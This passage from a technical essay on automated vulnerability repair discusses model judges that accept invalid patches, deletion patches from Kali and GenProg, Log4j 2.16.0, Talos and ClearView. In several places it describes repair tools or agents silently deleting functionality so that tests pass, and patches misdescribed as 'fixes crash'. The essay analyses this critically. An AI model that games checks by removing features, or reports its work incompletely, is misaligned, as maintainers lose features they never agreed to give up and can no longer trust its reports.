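CodeMender was still in preview in November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats* (2026). The article's only performance figure is an estimate from Thales, a customer, that CodeMender could cut the time needed to discover vulnerabilities by more than 95%. That figure does not measure patch quality. Google does not appear to have published an error rate for the judge.

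### How often model judges are right

In a separate Google study, *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge 115 patches for 48 bugs that Google's sanitizers had found. Every patch had already passed the test that reproduced the bug. The model accepted 41 of the 44 patches that the consensus of three human raters deemed valid, but also 22 of the 71 deemed invalid.

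For each bug, the judge received a list of requirements that would not be available for a new vulnerability, because a model had drafted it from the developers' fix and two people had then checked and corrected it. When the judge received the developers' fix instead of this list, the share of its accepted patches that were valid fell from 65% to 56%. In a larger run, the judge rejected five patches for compilation errors, although all five had compiled and passed the reproduction test.

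In this study, a patch could be rated "invalid" for breaking a coding-style rule as well as for losing behaviour. The human raters also found the task hard. They agreed unanimously on only 81 of the 115 patches before discussion, and 14 of the judge's 22 wrong acceptances were among the patches they had disagreed on.

A judge that accepts 22 of 71 bad patches (31%) is less protective in a repair loop that retries after each rejection. If an agent made three bad attempts, each with an independent 31% chance of acceptance, there would be a 67% chance of at least one getting through. But the judge's feedback could also lead the agent to a good patch first. Neither Google's study nor its CodeMender pages measure which effect is larger.

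Other studies compare model judges with test results. *PATCHEVAL* (2025) reports that the judges agreed with dynamic testing on about 80% of vulnerability patches, and recommends treating the tests as the standard. In *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 predicted with 93% accuracy whether patches would pass their tests. It didn't run the tests, but it could read them and the reference patch. Some of its mistakes came from assuming what a function did instead of tracing it. These scores are a poor measure of how well judges catch deletions, because a judge that correctly rejects a deletion the tests missed is marked wrong.

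### Asking the judge for an input

A witness is an input that shows a difference between two programs. Anyone can check one by running both programs on it, whether a fuzzer or a model proposed it. If a judge decides that the programs are not equivalent, a repair loop can request a witness and run it before acting on the verdict. A verdict that the programs are equivalent has no similar check, because it is a claim about every benign input.

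In *Functionally Equivalent or Not?*, Kachroo, Hui and colleagues (2026) take this approach with FEAGENT, a system from Amazon. They warn that a model given both programs may reason its way to the false conclusion that they behave the same. In FEAGENT, one model therefore proposes inputs, and two others each predict how one of the programs will behave on them, without access to the other program. Ordinary code compares the predictions, and FEAGENT can answer "unclear" if the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.

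Kachroo and colleagues tested FEAGENT on 331 patches from a coding agent that had passed all their tests. FEAGENT compared each patch with a reference fix and reported a difference for 109. The researchers then ran both versions on an input suggested by FEAGENT's reasoning, which confirmed a difference for 94 patches, showed none for 14 and was inconclusive for one. In one confirmed case, from the web framework Django, both versions returned the same value, but the reference fix cleared a whole cache while the patch cleared only the default part. Without these runs, a developer could not have told the 94 confirmed differences from the other 15 reports. The researchers did not run the 222 patches that FEAGENT had not flagged, so they don't know how many differences it missed.

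A judge is still useful when nobody can build or run the program, and it can weigh evidence about the developers' intentions, which comparing outputs does not capture. *EviRepair* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines a model's judgement with execution. Before the system writes a patch, one agent lists the inputs the patch must block and the legitimate behaviours it must keep. A second agent writes the patch and runs every item on the list as a test. A separate reviewer, which cannot see the second agent's reasoning, approves the patch only if it passes every test and fixes the cause.

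Averaged over three models, EviRepair solved 79% of the tasks in *PATCHEVAL*, compared with 70% for Codex and 72% for OpenCode, another coding agent. These results are for the whole system, so they do not show how many bad patches the list of legitimate behaviours stopped. For OpenSC, one entry requiring that a valid name still produce a file would have been enough to reject the patch with the reversed condition. If the agent had left that entry out, the patch could have passed the tests on the list, leaving only the reviewer to catch the mistake.

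## When removing the feature is the right repair

Some correct fixes that DeepDiff flagged deliberately changed how the program behaves on benign inputs. Developers sometimes go further and remove a whole feature. A check that requires the patched program to match the original on benign inputs would reject such a repair.

### Three correct deletions by Kali

Kali, which edits programs only by deleting functionality, found correct patches for 3 of 105 defects. Qi and colleagues judged these patches correct because they had the same effect as the developers' changes.

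The Python patch removed support for two-digit years. In outline, the original code was:

```
if (y < 1000) {
    // 0 to 68 become 2000 to 2068, and 69 to 99 become 1969 to 1999
    // any other year is an error
}
p->tm_year = y - 1900;
```

Kali disabled the block that turned the year 70 into 1970 by changing its condition to `y < 1000 && !1`, which is never true. Python's developers deleted the block, which has the same effect. The old code worked as designed and the developers removed it deliberately, so the failing test must have reflected their decision. Qi and colleagues counted 36 of the 105 "defects" as deliberate changes in functionality.

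One of the PHP patches removed an obsolete limit in a function that compares strings:

```
if (len > s1_len - offset)
    len = s1_len - offset;
```

This code capped the number of characters compared at the number left in the first string. If "de" was left and the caller asked to compare three characters with "def", the function compared only two, so the strings could count as equal. Kali disabled the `if`, and the developers deleted it.

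The other PHP defect was in code that joins buffered text to new output. When the buffer was empty, an `else` branch set the result to NULL and lost the new output. Kali forced the condition to true, so the code always joins the two, and an empty buffer leaves the new output unchanged. The developers kept the `else` branch but made it copy the new output, which has the same result. Kali's edit counts as functionality deletion, but it restored the lost output.

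Each patch changes the result for inputs that the original handled without crashing, so the equivalence rule would reject all three. The developers wanted the new behaviour, and that, rather than the form of the edit, distinguishes these patches from GenProg's patch for nullhttpd, which stopped the server from recognising POST requests.

### Log4j 2.16.0

Log4j is a widely used Java library for writing log messages. It supports lookups, which are expressions such as `${java:version}` that it replaces with a value. Some lookups use JNDI, a Java interface for fetching objects by name, including from other computers.

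Before version 2.15.0, Log4j resolved lookups inside log messages. Programs often log text that users supply, such as the username in a failed login. An attacker could put a JNDI lookup in that text and make Log4j load and run code from a server the attacker controlled, as the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache Log4j CVEs* explains. This vulnerability, disclosed in December 2021, became known as Log4Shell.

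Patch A's bounds check has no obvious equivalent here. An index of 200 is too large for `get` regardless of who supplies it, whereas the danger of a JNDI lookup depends on who wrote it. Once a program has combined its own text with untrusted input, Log4j cannot distinguish the two.

Apache tried a narrower fix before removing anything. Log4j 2.15.0 stopped resolving lookups in messages by default, though administrators could turn them back on. It also limited JNDI lookups over LDAP, a protocol for querying directories, to the local machine by default, according to Ignite Realtime's *Update Log4j dependency to 2.16.0 to address Log4Shell/LogJam*.

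This fix left another route open. Administrators can define a layout, a template for each log line, that includes values the program has stored, such as the user's login name. Apache Log4j's *JNDI lookups in layout (not message patterns) enabled in Log4j2 < 2.16.0* warns that lookups in layouts still resolved recursively. Log4j would insert the login name and then resolve any lookup inside it, so an attacker could use a JNDI lookup as a login name. Apache first described this as a denial-of-service problem, but Log4j's security page later rated it critical because it allowed remote code execution in certain non-default configurations.

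Version 2.16.0 followed within days, removing message lookups completely and disabling JNDI unless an administrator set `log4j2.enableJndi` to true. Apache Log4j said in its announcement that leaving JNDI on by default created "an undue risk for our users", and that removing message lookups was a hardening measure not required to fix the original vulnerability. The Register's *Apache takes off, nukes insecure feature at the heart of Log4j* (2021) reports the project's argument, made in the release notes, that most users were unlikely to be using JNDI.

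The patch removed some harmless behaviour. A message containing `${java:version}` now appears in the log as written, so that message is a witness input against the patch. The content management system brXM used a JNDI lookup to sort log events by application. According to OneHippo, that lookup was not a vulnerability, but brXM's developers had to write a replacement that did the lookup without Log4j.

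Later releases tightened the restrictions and then partly relaxed them. Apache Log4j's later vulnerability list gives 2.17.0, not 2.16.0, as the fix for the layout problem on current versions of Java, so the removals in 2.16.0 may not have been enough. Version 2.17.1 then restricted lookups in a way that broke some users' log file settings. According to Apache Log4j's *Release notes*, 2.17.2 allowed recursion again, but only for properties defined in the configuration file.

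### Talos: disabling a function until a patch arrives

Removing a feature can also be a temporary measure. Huang, D'Angelo and colleagues (2017), in *Talos*, found that five open-source programs took an average of 52 days to release a patch after a vulnerability became public. Administrators can sometimes turn off the vulnerable feature while they wait, but a suitable setting existed for only about 25% of the vulnerabilities the researchers checked.

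Their tool, Talos, adds the missing switches. It needs only the name of the vulnerable function, and inserts a check at the top:

```
int example_function(...) {
    if (switched_off(option))
        return ERROR_CODE;
    /* original function body */
}
```

Developers can also ship an emergency patch that returns the error code unconditionally. That patch has the same form as Patch B for `get`, but Talos chooses the return value more carefully than Kali does, by looking for one that the function's callers already treat as a failure. For example, if a branch logs an error and then returns a constant, Talos uses that constant. It returns NULL only if at least one caller checks for it. If a function has no error code, Talos can sometimes infer one from related functions or disable the callers instead.

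Huang and colleagues tested Talos against exploits for 11 vulnerabilities in two web servers, a web proxy, an FTP server and a database. It stopped all 11. Disabling eight of the programs' functions caused little or no loss of functionality, while disabling the other three caused a major loss.

One of the better results was in the web server lighttpd, where the vulnerable function decoded passwords for basic authentication. Disabling that function broke basic authentication but left the other login methods working, while the published workaround turned off every login method.

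In the three bad cases, the vulnerable code was central to the program. In one, lighttpd refused every request, and in another, the proxy Squid did the same. In the third, lighttpd returned "400 - Bad Request" for every request that named a host, much as GenProg's nullhttpd did for every POST request.

The count of eight is somewhat generous. In one of those cases, Talos wrongly inferred that a function in the database SQLite could return NULL. The function's caller did not check for NULL, so SQLite crashed whenever someone used collation, which controls how text is sorted. Huang and colleagues still classed the loss as minor because collation is not a core feature and SQLite works normally after a restart. They accept that stopping a more serious attack may cause denial of service.

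The Talos evaluation also tried 320 switches one at a time and ran each program's tests. For 71.3% of the switches, all the tests of major functionality passed. Talos could disable about 75% of the functions in the five programs. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate that Talos could block 53.5% of vulnerabilities without major loss of functionality. This assumes that vulnerabilities are spread evenly across functions, which may not be true.

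A narrower patch is better when one is available. Senx (Huang and Lie, 2017, *Sound Patch Generation for Vulnerabilities*) reuses Talos's error codes but usually returns one only when the current input would cause a violation. It correctly patched 32 of 42 vulnerabilities and declined to patch the other 10. Unlike Talos, Senx needs a triggering input and must work out the exact condition for the violation, so Talos can help where Senx cannot.

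### ClearView: keeping Firefox running

ClearView repairs a running program, mainly to keep it working after an attack. It first observes normal executions and learns invariants, meaning conditions that held in all of them. When a monitor detects a crash or an illegal memory write, ClearView looks for a nearby invariant that the attack violated. It then tries patches that act only when that invariant fails, for example by returning early or by setting a variable to an allowed value.

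A team of attackers tested ClearView with web pages that exploited 10 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Qi and colleagues report that ClearView patched 7 during the exercise. A configuration change and a broader set of learning examples later brought the total to 9. With each of the 9 patches, Firefox survived the attack and then correctly displayed 57 ordinary pages that ClearView had not seen.

Qi and colleagues judged at least 4 of the 9 patches correct. ClearView was not designed for correctness, and it is not always clear what a browser should display for a page built to attack it. Being able to keep working matters more to the user than a perfect result on the attacker's page.

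ClearView's conditional patches preserve more functionality than a switch that disables a whole function, but ClearView learns the conditions from a limited number of examples. A legitimate page could violate an invariant that happened to hold on every page used for learning. The patch would then treat that page as an attack and might cut its processing short. The results on the 57 test pages are reassuring but do not rule this out.

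### What makes a removal acceptable

Unlike a silent deletion, an acceptable removal is intentional and limited to a known feature, the people affected can find out about it, and someone with the authority to decide has accepted the loss.

| Removal | Intended | Stated | Limited to | Accepted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit years in Python | Yes | The old code issued a deprecation warning | Years below 1000 | Python's developers |
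| Lookups in Log4j 2.16.0 | Yes | In the release announcement | Message lookups and JNDI | Log4j's maintainers |
| Password decoding in lighttpd, with Talos | Yes | Only if someone identifies the loss and tells users | Basic authentication | The developer or the server's operator |
| POST requests in nullhttpd, with GenProg | No | No | Nobody set a limit | Nobody |

Talos meets these conditions only with human help, because it can identify the function it has disabled but not the feature that depends on it. Huang and colleagues identified the lost features by studying each program's documentation and running tests. An administrator would need the same information before agreeing to disable anything. Whoever installs ClearView must accept the risk in advance, because nobody reviews each patch before it takes effect.

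A tool can check the limit automatically if a developer writes it as a patch specification. For Python's two-digit years, it could be:

```
assert(y < 1000 || tm_year == tm_year_prev);   // other years: same result
assert(y >= 1000 || tm_year == y - 1900);      // removed feature: plain conversion
```

The first line allows the new behaviour only for years below 1000, and the second defines that behaviour. A patch that returned zero for every date would fail both. The equivalence check still applies to everything outside the removed feature.

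Who should decide whether to remove a feature depends on who would lose it. An operator can disable a feature on their own server, but a change to the default affects everyone who installs the next version, so that decision belongs to the maintainers. Apache Logging Services' *Security* now requires a review of the project's threat model (its statement of which attacks the software should withstand) whenever a security-relevant default changes. The project's management committee reviews the resulting edits. A repair agent can propose a removal under such a process, but it should not also accept it. If the agent describes the patch only as "fixes crash", a maintainer who merges it has not agreed to lose the feature.

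### Temporary removals and features with few users

A temporary removal can meet all four conditions at first and fail them later. Huang and colleagues ask users to accept the loss "until a patch is issued", but also recommend Talos for unsupported software, which may never get a patch. An operator who agreed to disable basic authentication for a few weeks has not agreed to lose it permanently. The decision should therefore specify a date or event after which someone must review it. If the software has no maintainer left, operators can still choose a permanent loss for their own servers, if they know it is permanent.

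Features with few users are harder to judge. Apache's argument that most users did not need JNDI was a reason to turn it off by default, but it did not help brXM, whose harmless lookup stopped working. The criterion lets maintainers act without every user's agreement, since otherwise one objection could keep a dangerous feature enabled for everyone, but they must consider the minority and tell them what will change. Log4j's announcement did this and gave JNDI users a way to turn it back on, although people who relied on message lookups got no such option.

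If a repair tool had silently removed the same lookup because no test covered it, brXM's developers might not have noticed until their log filters stopped working. Deleting a rarely used feature is less likely to fail a test, but low usage does not show that anyone has agreed to the deletion.
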